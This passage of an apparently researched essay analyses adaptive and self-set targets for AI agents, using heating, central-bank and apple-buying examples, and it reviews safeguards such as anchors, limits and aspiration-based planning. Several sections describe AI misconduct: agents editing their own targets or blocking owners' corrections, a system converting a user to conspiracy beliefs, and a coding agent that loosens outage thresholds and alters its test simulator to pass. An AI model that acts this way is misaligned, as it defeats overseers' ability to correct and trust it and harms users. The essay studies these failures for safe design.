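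Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes agents that pursue surprise in this way. As evidence that people value improvement for its own sake, he cites experiments in which they preferred a rising series of payments even when it brought them less money in total. His main question is how an agent could choose its own goals. In his model, a goal is a situation to reach, and reaching it is worth 1. The agent favours the goal with the largest expected prediction error, the discounted sum of future differences between what happens and what it predicted. As in the equivalence proof for drive reduction, most of the terms cancel, which leaves

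expected prediction error = V − V̂

V is the value that pursuing the goal will really bring, and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of it.

Suppose a maze has an exit five steps away, the discount factor is 0.9, and scoring stops when the agent arrives. Reaching the exit is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the agent's estimate is 0.2, the prediction error is 0.39. Once the agent has learned the way, its estimate is also 0.59 and the error is zero, so the agent no longer favors the exit. Gershman calls this quenching. A tower 20 steps away is worth only 0.12, but if the agent's estimate for it is zero, the error is 0.12 and the tower is now the better goal.

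Gershman expects such an agent to keep choosing goals it does not yet know how to achieve, "leading to truly open-ended learning". That requires an endless supply of goals. In a maze with 1,000 places to reach, the agent could eventually master all of them, after which every difference would be zero. In a second version of the model, which gives some weight to V itself, the agent would then turn to ordinary value maximisation.

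The supply of new goals also depends on how the designer describes them. If 100, 200 and 300 paperclips each count as a separate goal, the agent can keep finding new goals by accumulating more paperclips. The same rule can therefore produce an agent that keeps learning new skills or one that keeps collecting the same thing.

An agent that wants large surprises could also get them by keeping its expectations low. Daswani and Leike observe that an agent with expectations fixed below the worst possible outcome would be happy at every step but would not act sensibly. Gershman similarly argues that an agent that slowed its own learning to preserve surprises would lose real value. A more basic difficulty is that the agent must forecast V more accurately than its own estimate V̂ does to choose a goal. Gershman says the framework has not yet been worked out as a practical algorithm, so his claim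 about open-ended learning still needs to be tested by experiment.

### Doses that raise the next dose

Keramati and Gutkin proposed letting the set-point adapt, and suggested that addiction may be a biological case in which meeting a target raises it. A small model shows when such a target would grow without limit. Suppose an animal takes enough of a drug each day to reach its target, which starts at one dose. Every dose raises later targets by a fixed amount, and 20% of the accumulated rise wears off each day.

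Whether intake levels off depends on whether the target recovers faster than the drug pushes it up. If each dose adds 0.1 to the target, daily intake climbs from one dose to two and levels off. If each dose adds 0.2, intake rises by 0.2 doses a day without end. If each dose adds 0.3, each day's increase is 10% larger than the last, and intake passes 18 doses after 20 days. Even in this last case, limiting the animal to one dose a day would make the target level off at 2.5.

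Experiments on rats resemble this in some respects. *The dark side of emotion* describes rats that could give themselves cocaine for either one hour or six hours a day. Only the six-hour group took more cocaine as the days went on. Researchers also measured each rat's reward threshold, the least electrical brain stimulation that the rat found rewarding. The threshold rose steadily in the six-hour group only. It rose before cocaine intake did, and it had not returned to its earlier level when the next session began. Studies of methamphetamine, heroin and nicotine gave similar results.

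*A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis* gives equations for a simulated drug user whose reward set-point falls exponentially while drug use continues and recovers during healthy behaviour. The set-point can shift with every dose, but the equations limit its movement in both directions. A set-point that starts above zero approaches zero but never passes it, and a single healthy period can raise it by no more than a constant λ.

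Researchers do not agree that a moving set-point causes escalation. *Incentive Salience, not Psychomotor Sensitization or Tolerance, Drives Escalation of Cocaine Self-Administration*, a 2025 study of rats, attributes it to incentive salience, the pull that a reward and its cues have on an animal. On this view, the drug becomes more attractive, but the animal does not necessarily need more of it to feel normal. Rising intake alone cannot show which explanation is right, because in Keramati and Gutkin's formula a growing bonus for taking the drug changes behaviour in the same way as a rising set-point.

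### Do failure and saturation stop the growth?

A defender of adaptive targets can reply that aspirations rise after success but also fall after failure, and that biological targets eventually reach the limits of the body.

*Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (Masuda and Nakamura, 2011) simulates players of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. After every round, a player's aspiration moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its latest payoff. The aspiration is therefore always an average of its starting value and past payoffs, so it stays within their range, which is 0 to 5 points in this game. Players earned about 1 point a round against an opponent that always betrayed them and more than 4.5 against one that always cooperated. In both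 cases, their average aspiration was almost the same as their average earnings.

Growth stops in this model because the aspiration falls as readily as it rises and the game has a highest payoff. Without a highest payoff, lowering the target after failure still limits growth, but less firmly. Suppose a rule raises the target by 2% after each success and lowers it by 2% after each failure, and higher targets are harder to meet. The target settles where the agent succeeds about half the time. If each failure lowers it by only 0.5%, it settles where the agent succeeds about one time in five. In both cases, the target depends on the agent's ability rather than on what people need, so it rises if the agent learns more or acquires more resources. Making the target fall faster after failure would hold it lower, but could also let it erode when the failures have nothing to do with people's needs.

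Saturation is a better safeguard where it exists. A stomach holds only so much food, and too much cocaine kills a rat. A quantity in software, such as the number of messages sent or accounts opened, can often grow a thousandfold before it reaches a comparable limit. Physical limits also tend to stop growth late. In the ventilated room, if J omits the heating bill, the fan would eventually reach its top speed and the target would stop having any effect, but by then the fan would be running at full power all day.

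## Who should set the targets and be able to change them?

When a target drifts or keeps growing, somebody has to notice and correct it. That person may benefit from the wrong value, like the landlord whose heating system lowered the temperature until tenants complained. The choice of who sets a target should therefore depend on what each candidate knows, whom they answer to and what they would gain from changing it.

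*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This includes setting new goals later, so tenants who can't change their heater's target have lost some control even if the heater works perfectly. Someone can also have control at one level but not at another. A tenant who can choose any temperature from 19 to 21 degrees controls the flat within a range that somebody else chose.

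### What each candidate knows and gains

The heating system has five possible setters:

| Setter | Knows most about | Answers to | Could gain by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the controller | how it behaves in many buildings | customers, investors, courts | choosing targets that make the product look good |
| Operator (the landlord) | the building and its costs | tenants, through the lease | lowering the target to save fuel |
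| User (the tenant) | their own comfort | nobody, within their own flat | raising the target if someone else pays |
| Public body | how cold affects a population's health | courts and voters | choosing whatever avoids blame |
| The agent | the latest readings | whoever can inspect it or switch it off | moving the target to where the room already is |

No candidate is the best choice for every decision. A public body can study when cold becomes dangerous, which a tenant may not know. But the tenant knows whether 19 degrees feels cold, and the public body can't know that one tenant has arthritis. A sensible division would let the public body set a minimum, the tenant choose a temperature above it and the agent decide when to run the boiler. The landlord could choose the boiler but would need the tenants' agreement to lower the target, because the landlord would save money while the tenants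 got colder. By the same reasoning, tenants who don't pay for fuel should not be able to raise the target without limit.

### The central bank as a precedent

Governments already divide decisions in this way when they manage inflation. A central bank raises or lowers interest rates to keep inflation near a target. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, Debelle and Fischer (1994) distinguish goal independence, which lets a bank choose its own goals, from instrument independence, which lets it choose how to reach them. They argue that a bank should have only instrument independence, because steadier inflation can make output less steady and they don't think the bank should decide how to trade one off against the other. Clear goals also let others hold the bank to account.

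Their argument covers the weights in an objective as well as its targets. Suppose a rise in oil prices forces a bank to divide 3 percentage points between inflation above its target and output below its normal level. The bank minimises

w × (inflation gap)² + (output gap)²

If w is 1, the bank accepts 1.5 points of extra inflation and 1.5 points of lost output. If w is 5, it accepts 0.5 points of extra inflation and 2.5 points of lost output. The inflation target is the same in both cases, so a government that set the target but left w to the bank would let the bank decide how deep the recession should be.

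British law deals with this by ranking the goals. The Bank of England must pursue price stability and, subject to that, support the government's policy on growth and employment (Reeves, 2024, *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee*). The law requires the Treasury to define price stability at least once every 12 months. In the 2024 remit, Reeves, as Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, kept the definition at 2% inflation a year. HM Treasury's *Monetary Policy Remit Budget 2025* (2025) presents the November 2025 letter that set the definition again. A committee at the Bank then chooses the interest rate.

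The Bank of England's inflation target stays the same when inflation misses it. HM Treasury explains that since 1997 the Governor of the Bank and the Chancellor have had to exchange open letters whenever inflation is more than 1 percentage point from the target. Inflation was 3.3% in March 2026, so the Bank of England (2026) had to explain why and describe how it would return inflation to 2%. The Chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), acknowledged a forecast that energy costs would put inflation at 3.3% again in the third quarter, but still referred to the 2% target. A floating goal that started at 2% and closed a tenth of its gap with actual inflation each month would have reached about 2.6% after six months of inflation at 3.3%.

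Keeping the target was harder in November 2022, when inflation was about 11%. The government promised then not to change the definition of price stability, and it repeated the promise a year later in HM Treasury's *Monetary Policy Remit Autumn Statement 2023* (2023).

In the United States, by contrast, Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and the Federal Reserve chose 2% as its inflation goal in 2012. In 2020 it announced that after a period of inflation below 2%, it would aim for somewhat more than 2% for a time, and in 2025 it dropped that strategy. Congress did not vote on either change. This arrangement makes good use of the central bank's expertise, but it lets the body that has to meet a target define it.

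Independence can also be partial. Debelle and Fischer mention a model by Lohmann (1992) in which the government can overrule the central bank but incurs a penalty for doing so. The bank then reacts proportionately more strongly to large disturbances than to small ones. For an AI system, the penalty for overriding a target could be having to publish the reasons, which would discourage casual changes without preventing urgent ones.

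### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Bank of England can't rewrite the Chancellor's letter setting its inflation target, and a separate body, the Office for National Statistics, measures inflation. An AI agent may be able to edit the file that contains its target or interfere with the sensor that measures its success. The British arrangement works partly because different people set the target, pursue it and measure the result. A designer would have to build that separation into an AI system.

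A central bank also has few instruments, all subject to law. An agent free to choose its means might deceive its users or take over equipment it doesn't need. An agent with instrument independence therefore needs limits on its means as well as a clear goal.

Inflation is a single published number for a whole country, but a chatbot may have millions of users with different needs, and there is no agreed measure of how well it has served them. A Chancellor also answers to Parliament and voters, whereas a company that sets a chatbot's targets answers mainly to its owners and customers.

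### When the system shapes what its users want

Users usually know most about their own needs, which is a reason to let them set the targets, but an AI system can influence the preferences from which it learns those targets. Suppose an assistant has to keep a person's daily use of an app near the level the person wants. The person wants to spend 20 minutes a day but spends 50. The assistant can close the gap by helping the person cut down or by persuading them that 50 minutes is fine, so a homeostatic objective gives no protection against persuasion.

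*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem with a model in which the person's preferences are part of the world that the system acts on. In the model, θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The function R_θ gives the score they would give each action while in that state. Since an action can change θ, the designer has to decide which θ to use when scoring each step.

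In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores every later showing at +100. Under Bob's preferences at each step, ten showings total −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. Under his original preferences, they total −1,000. If doing nothing scores zero, a system that maximises the total under his preferences at each step gains by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to this objective.

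They compare eight ways to choose whose preferences count, and find a serious weakness in each:

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | the system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | the system may prevent a legitimate change of mind |
| Those the person would have had without the system | the system can't help the person improve on them |
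| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | doing nothing is often the only option |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | the system can still gain from clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | the designer has to know which set that is |
| All the sets the person could come to have, none worse off than without the system | doing nothing is often the only option |

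Relying on a person's initial preferences can also make that person unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him dislike it. A system that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and stay one, even though he would score every step as a poet at −10. Asking people again later doesn't always help, because once Bob has been converted to believing conspiracy theories, he would ask for more of them.

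Carroll and colleagues built these small examples to show that each rule can fail, so the examples don't indicate how often the rules would fail with real users. The researchers also assume that the designer knows people's preferences and how they change, which strengthens the conclusion because the rules fail even with that knowledge. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people often help one another without settling which of a person's changing preferences should count.

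In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the next month that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The case shows that users' approval can be a poor guide to what serves them, but it doesn't show that the model changed what they wanted.

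### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) accepts that AI systems will influence people's preferences and proposes rules for how they may do so. The system would try to improve a person's estimated well-being under five constraints. It should avoid creating too much conflict between the person's immediate wants and deeper values, and the person should still endorse the result afterwards. It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open. It should also stay within a limit on how much it influences them.

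To measure influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. If D(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the constraint is

D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T) ≤ B, with D(t) ≤ δ at every step

Suppose that without the assistant, a person would keep wanting to use an app for 20 minutes a day, but the assistant permanently raises this to 21. D is then 1 every day, which uses 30 units of the budget in 30 days. Raising it to 30 minutes for three days would also use 30 units. A small lasting change can therefore use as much of the budget as a large brief one.

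Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on how fast preferences may change, but the formula limits how far they may be from the baseline. With a δ of 5, the preferred time could jump from 20 to 25 minutes in a day but could never reach 26, however slowly it rose. The formula also compares averages, so if the assistant were equally likely to raise or lower the preferred time by 15 minutes, the average would stay at 20 and the formula would show no influence.

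The requirement that people endorse the result afterwards is weak by itself, because Bob would endorse his conversion once he had been converted. The limits on influence and on false beliefs would have to prevent the conversion.

Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline and the values of B and δ open. They suggest that a teaching system might use a human tutor as its baseline, and they acknowledge that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Somebody would still have to choose B and δ, and a company that earns more when people use its product longer would benefit from a larger B. The proposal is a mathematical sketch that they have not tested in experiments.

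### An agent that can edit its target

An agent that sets its own target may find it easier to change the target than to reach it. Suppose the agent is 10 units below its target. Reaching the target takes 10 units of effort, while editing it to match the present state takes 1. The agent also incurs a penalty equal to the square of any remaining gap.

| Option | Score by the target in force afterwards | Score by the present target |
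|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −100 | −100 |
| Close the gap | −10 | −10 |
| Edit the target | −1 | −101 |

An agent that scores future outcomes by whatever target is in force at the time will prefer changing the target to meeting it. Scoring those outcomes by its present target instead makes the agent prefer to meet that target.

However, an agent that scores outcomes by its present target may resist when people try to change that target. Suppose the agent has reached its target and its owner wants to lower the target by 10. The agent predicts that it would then lower the quantity by 10, which scores −100 by its present target. If blocking the change lowers its score by 2, the agent scores higher by blocking it. This weakens the claim by Pihlakas and Three Laws that an agent on target has no strong reason to stop a person from giving it a new target.

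Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse both problems in a small grid world. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent gets the correct reward function if it visits the user, and it can also change the rewards itself by standing on certain squares. What the best policy does depends on how the agent judges the future:

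| How the agent judges the future | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward function in force at each step | makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| By its present reward function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its behaviour | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, ignoring later changes | does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
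| By what the user really wants, which it tries to learn | visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

An agent that ignores later changes plans as if its present reward function will govern everything it does, and therefore sees no benefit in preventing a correction. In the example of the owner who wants to lower the target, this agent would expect to stay on target whatever the owner did, so it would not spend 2 units on blocking the revision. But it would also have no reason to protect its target from an accident or a stranger. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function matters more than letting the user change it.

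An agent that tries to learn what the user wants has a reason to seek corrections, but it may do so in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user. It may also ignore a correction that it wrongly judges to be uninformative. In another design, the agent works out what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating the user, because its actual behaviour can't change the answer. This resembles the rule, in Carroll and colleagues' comparison, that counts the preferences a person would have had without the system.

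These results describe ideal agents and assume, among other things, that the reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the learning algorithm may matter too. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, may naturally ignore later changes to the reward function, while some versions of SARSA may take them into account. An engineer who chose between them for speed could therefore also affect how the agent responds to correction.

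### Letting the agent change only some goals

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes that agents be allowed to set minor goals for themselves but need approval for major ones. The design has five layers, from highest to lowest priority: safety rules, the agent's founding mission, the owner's goal, improvements the agent has derived from experience, and the current task. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but may not override it.

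If the owner has not set a new goal, the agent may adopt a subgoal that stays within its existing goals and needs no new permissions. The subgoal must also be measurable and reversible, with a limit on time or budget. The owner has to approve any change to the mission, the privacy policy, the intended users, the maximum level of autonomy or the agent's effects on the outside world.

Suppose an agent has to keep an office at 21 degrees and notices that the room overheats on sunny mornings. It could set itself the goal of cutting the excess to half a degree within a month, but it could not change the target to 19, because the owner chose 21. If the owner had asked only for "a comfortable office", it would be less clear whether the agent could choose 19 degrees, because it could treat that as a more precise version of the owner's goal.

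Yang enforces these boundaries through separate services rather than relying on the agent to respect them. The services control the agent's permissions, tests and shutdown mechanism, and the agent can't alter them. This stops the agent from taking the easy route of editing its target, however it evaluates future outcomes. The owner may still make a bad decision, because the agent may help write the proposal the owner has to approve. The design also gives the final say to the owner, who may be the landlord rather than the tenants.

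Yang calls the safety rules immutable. If nobody could change them, a mistake in them would be permanent. Chin and colleagues count the inability to change goals as a way of losing control. Yang's proposal is a design with no implementation or study of its effects on people, so there is no evidence yet that owners would approve the right changes.

AI companies already use layers of written principles for their deployed models. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised several times in 2025, ranks its own rules above instructions from businesses that build on OpenAI's models, and ranks those instructions above users' requests. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets businesses adjust the models' default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and lets users adjust it within the limits those businesses set. Anthropic expects to revise the document and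 has asked Claude models for feedback on it.

Neither company needs outside approval to revise its principles, so both have what Debelle and Fischer call goal independence. They also train the models and run many of the tests of whether the models follow those principles. This would be like letting the Bank of England choose its own inflation target and compile the price index.

Requiring outside approval for every change could delay urgent fixes, though. OpenAI was able to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it didn't need anyone's approval. A company could be allowed to restore an earlier target immediately, while an outside body reviewed any new target before it took effect.

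## Can a target adapt and still stay bounded?

People can review a target that changes once a year, but not one that changes at every step. An adaptive target therefore needs safeguards that work between reviews. Designers can pull the target back towards a fixed value, confine it to a range, limit how fast it can change, or calculate each new target from an overall one. They can also keep revising the objective as they watch the agent act.

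### Pulling the target back

In the draughty room, the floating target g moved towards the temperature x at every step, and the draught carried both of them down for as long as it lasted. An anchor adds a pull towards a fixed value g₀:

change in x = b(g − x) + d

change in g = a(x − g) + c(g₀ − g)

Here c is the strength of the pull. Once the temperature has stopped changing, the first equation gives x − g = d/b. Putting this into the second equation and setting the change in g to zero gives

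g = g₀ + ad/(bc)

With a = 0.1, b = 0.5, d = −0.2 and c = 0.05, the target falls 0.8 degrees and settles at 19.2, and the room settles at 18.8. Without the anchor, the room had cooled below 10 degrees after 300 steps. When the draught ends, the anchored target climbs back to 20, halving the remaining gap about every 17 steps. The anchor also keeps random disturbances from making the target drift ever further from 20. If they typically change the temperature by 1 degree a step, the target typically stays within about 0.6 degrees of 20, however long the heater runs.

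A stronger anchor reduces useful adaptation as well as drift. Suppose an anchored target follows a good estimate of the temperature the tenants need. If that need changes, the target moves only a/(a + c) of the way to the new value.

| Strength of the anchor, c | Drift caused by the draught | Share of a real change that the target follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100% |
| 0.01 | 4.0 degrees | 91% |
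| 0.05 | 0.8 degrees | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 degrees | 33% |

An anchor limits the damage from a badly chosen update rule, but it doesn't make the rule useful. Its pull depends only on how far the target is from g₀, not on why the target moved. In the draughty room, a fixed target would have been even better than the anchored one, since it keeps the room at 19.6 degrees.

The formula also gives a separate limit for each draught. A draught ten times as strong shifts the target by 8 degrees. If the heater reaches its maximum output, the target keeps falling, two-thirds as fast as the room. In the earlier example, where the heater could add only 0.15 degrees a step against a draught of 0.2, the gap between room and target would widen by about 1.7 degrees every 100 steps. An operator watching the gap could at least notice this, whereas with a floating target the gap levelled off at half a degree.

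An anchor keeps a growing target bounded only if it pulls the target back at a higher rate than the target grows. Suppose a target starts at 100 paperclips and grows by 2% a round, while an anchor removes 5% of its distance from 100 each round. The target settles at about 167. If the anchor removes only 1%, the target grows without limit.

The anchor g₀ bounds the target only while it stays fixed. If a maintenance routine resets g₀ to the current target at the start of every winter, each long draught lowers the target by another 0.8 degrees.

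### Hard limits

A hard limit keeps the target from passing a chosen value, whatever the update rule proposes. It holds however large the disturbance or poor the rule, as long as the program enforcing it works and the agent cannot edit it. The limit applies only to the target, so the room can still be at 15 degrees if the heater is too weak.

With a lower limit of 19 degrees, the unanchored target in the draughty room reaches the limit after about 32 steps. From then on, the heater has a fixed target of 19, with the room at 18.6. Similarly, a paperclip target that rises by 2% a round from 100 reaches a cap of 1,000 after 117 rounds and stays there. A limit that the designer meant as an emergency stop may therefore become the everyday target.

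Limits don't stop a target from drifting between them. If random disturbances push a floating target up as often as down, it eventually becomes about equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted range.

In Khan's rule for energy, a lower limit of 0.5 on the target could leave it higher after a temporary shortage than before. The program could avoid this by storing the value the target would have without the limit. When stress rises by 0.3, the stored value falls from 0.7 to 0.1, and when stress falls back, it returns to 0.7. The agent uses 0.5 while the stored value is below 0.5, so its target doesn't respond to the first part of the recovery.

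Operators can use the limits as an alarm. A target that stays at a limit for a long time suggests that either the rule is drifting or conditions have gone beyond what the designer planned for.

### Limits on speed

A rate limit caps how much the target can change in a given time. If the floating target can fall by no more than 0.01 degrees a step, and somebody reviews it every 50 steps, it can fall by at most half a degree between reviews. But without effective reviews, it can fall by 1 degree in 100 steps and 10 degrees in 1,000.

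The reviewer has to compare the target with what people need or with its original value. A reviewer who compares it only with the value at the last review will never see a change of more than half a degree, just as the fisheries scientists Pauly described missed the long decline in fish stocks. The limit should also be set by calendar time rather than per step, because a faster computer that runs ten times as many steps in a day could otherwise change the target ten times as much before the next review.

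Rate limits also delay changes that people want. At 0.01 degrees a step, raising the target by 2 degrees for a sick tenant takes 200 steps. A designer might let the target rise quickly and fall slowly, but then random fluctuations push it upwards. Suppose an update rule proposes changes of +0.03 and −0.03 degrees equally often, and the program limits every fall to 0.01. The target then rises by an average of 0.01 degrees a step, even though the proposed changes average zero.

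### Splitting one total into many targets

SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that recalculate their targets at every step in a way that preserves an overall target, called an aspiration. In the simplest case, the aspiration is the total amount of something that the agent should obtain on average over a whole task. The agent aims for that amount, whereas a satisficing agent would also accept any larger amount.

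The post *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* illustrates the method with a household robot that buys apples. The robot first works out the smallest and largest totals it could expect from each situation and each action, which the post calls feasibility intervals. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples, so the interval there is 3 to 6. At home it has three options:

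| Action | Smallest expected total | Largest expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the market | 3 | 6 |
| Take public transport, which arrives in time with probability 2/3 | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the household wants 2.5 apples on average and the robot takes public transport. The aspiration of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, it therefore aims for the value a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If it arrives too late, its new target is 0. The average is still

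2/3 × 3.75 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.5

At the market, the robot can meet its target of 3.75 by buying two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack with probability 3/4.

The target has risen by half in one case and dropped to zero in the other, but it has not drifted. The probability-weighted average of the possible new targets, plus anything the agent expects to collect on the way, always equals the old target. The higher target after good luck therefore offsets the lower one after bad luck, whereas a floating goal drops after bad luck with nothing to offset it.

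The post proves that this method meets the aspiration on average if three conditions hold. The aspiration must start within the feasibility interval, which is initially 0 to 6 apples in this example, so a request for 7 would fail. The robot's model of the world must be correct. Finally, the task must have a finite number of situations, and the robot must be unable to return to any situation it has left.

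A simpler method would subtract from the target whatever the agent has already received, but this can make the target impossible to meet. In an example from *Aspiration based Q learning*, an agent with a target of 10 is equally likely to reach either of two situations. In one, it has already received 15, so it would need −5 more, which it cannot get. In the other, it still needs 9 and gets it. Its average total is therefore 12.5 instead of 10.

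A target that is out of reach from the start is a problem for learning agents too. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes agents that choose among options with random payoffs. If the level they consider satisfactory is unattainable, every option falls short and their exploration doesn't settle. As a remedy, the paper tests adjusting the level based on observations, which makes the overall target adaptive again.

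### What the average leaves out

An agent can meet a target on average even when every possible outcome is terrible. In an example from the post on aspiration-based designs, an agent has to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature. It could do so on average by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

The actual method avoids such extremes where it can by keeping the target for each action close to the current one. But the range for walking, 3 to 6, does not contain 2.5, so the robot has to set its target for walking to the nearest possible value, 3. It can still meet the aspiration by walking with probability 5/6 and staying at home otherwise, but once it sets off, it has to buy as few apples as it can. Any agent whose target is at either end of its interval behaves like a minimiser or a maximiser from then on. The post suggests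 calculating the intervals from two more moderate policies instead, which would keep the agent away from the real extremes.

A wrong model also breaks the guarantee. If public transport arrives in time only half the time, the robot brings home an average of 1.875 apples instead of 2.5, and it repeats the mistake on every trip. Feedback from outside the plan can limit this kind of error. In a larger version of the example, the household eats 21 apples a week and wants to keep 5 in reserve, so it sets the weekly target by the rule

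target = 21 + (5 − apples in stock)

If the robot always brings home 10% fewer apples than the household asks for, the reserve falls to about 2.7 apples and stays there, and the weekly target settles at about 23.3. The errors don't accumulate because the household counts the apples it has.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The aspiration becomes a set of acceptable combinations, such as any mix of 10 apples and oranges that costs no more than one euro per fruit. At each step, the agent shifts this set to fit what each action can achieve and shrinks it if necessary. It then mixes actions so that the average result stays inside the original set. The guarantee still requires a finite, known world without loops.

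Many policies can meet such an aspiration, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. For example, it could prefer actions close to a default policy learned from people, or avoid situations where a malfunction could cause great disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against optimising these criteria fully, because that could bring back the problems of maximisation. They prefer some randomness, since a random choice among adequate actions is unlikely to be harmful in a special way.

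There is little evidence that this works in practice. In numerical experiments on randomly generated decision trees, Dima and colleagues measured how quickly the algorithm could find the policies it needs for its calculations, but not whether the safety criteria prevent harm. *Aspiration based Q learning* reports on an earlier two-month project testing agents that had to learn the feasibility intervals from experience. The results were promising in simple choices among options but fell short in more complex worlds.

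The post's plausible explanation is that an ordinary Q-learning agent only has to identify the best action, so it can do well with inaccurate estimates of each action's value. An agent that has to place its target a quarter of the way along an interval needs accurate estimates of both endpoints. In two of the test environments, rescaling the target matched simple subtraction only after training was extended from 100,000 steps to a million. Dima and colleagues report preliminary results suggesting that learning is viable with a single quantity.

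### Revising the objective while the agent runs

All the safeguards so far depend on numbers that people choose in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses what can go wrong when people must choose the whole objective in advance. It considers objectives that score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them, a class that includes keeping a room at 20 degrees. The designer can convey only part of what people want, and a highly capable agent maximises the resulting proxy.

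Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. In the first, a robot with random, untrained controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximises a random objective and rearranges the world to suit that objective, which would probably be far worse.

They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain at least this much information about what people want:

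information ≥ D/p

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. D grows as the results of maximising a random objective get worse relative to the threshold, and it is roughly proportional to the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The designer has to supply that much information about 1/p times because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the agent needs a long list of alternatives.

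Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the corresponding figure for a random objective is 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the designer has to convey at least 4 million bits. A person's choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million choices, which a large company could collect. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be impractically large. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out some safe outcome takes less information than describing one in full, especially if safe outcomes are common. The bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which the paper does not measure.

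The proof also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem relaxes this by letting similar outcomes share the same value, and the bound keeps the same form. Both theorems assume the agent is a perfect maximiser.

Being bounded isn't enough to exempt a homeostatic objective from the argument. "Exactly 100 paperclips" gives the same top score to every world with 100 paperclips in the bin, whatever else happens in that world. An agent that chooses at random among moderate ways of meeting the target fits the theorem's assumptions less well, because Marklund and colleagues regard simple or random behaviour as safe.

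Their third theorem concerns a less capable agent. It maximises

λ × proxy score − distance from harmless behaviour

where λ is the strength of optimisation. The second term acts like an anchor on the agent's behaviour. If some harmless policies are better than others, then even a proxy with very little information can improve on harmless behaviour at some value of λ. The theorem doesn't tell the designer how to find that value. In practice, developers use similar methods when they keep a language model close to its original behaviour during further training or stop the training early.

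None of these theorems covers an objective that people keep revising. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to do better, because designers can give feedback on what they see the agent do, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. They leave the question of when this prevents catastrophe to future work.

The proof does suggest why updating could help. Much of the required information is about outcomes in circumstances that never arise. If designers could wait until they knew which outcomes were attainable, they would have to judge only those. In a simplified version of the problem that Marklund and colleagues use to explain their proof, waiting reduces the information required from 4 million bits to about 4. This assumes that people can judge an outcome before it happens, or at least while they can still reverse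 it.

One of their examples shows how updating the objective could fail. A coding agent for an electricity company scores higher when there are fewer outages and when its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. A manager who revised the objective by looking only at outages and test results would see improvement until a major blackout. Someone who also inspected the thresholds could correct the objective in time, as long as the agent changed them slowly enough for people to review. Revision therefore works better when the agent's changes are rate-limited, and it needs evidence that the agent's score doesn't already include.

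### Are the safeguards just more set-points?

Each of these safeguards depends on values that somebody had to choose: g₀ and c for an anchor, the end points for a hard limit, and the overall total for aspiration-based planning. Even a person who keeps revising an objective needs a standard for what counts as an improvement. A sceptic could therefore say that adaptive targets only replace the problem of choosing one number with the problem of choosing another.

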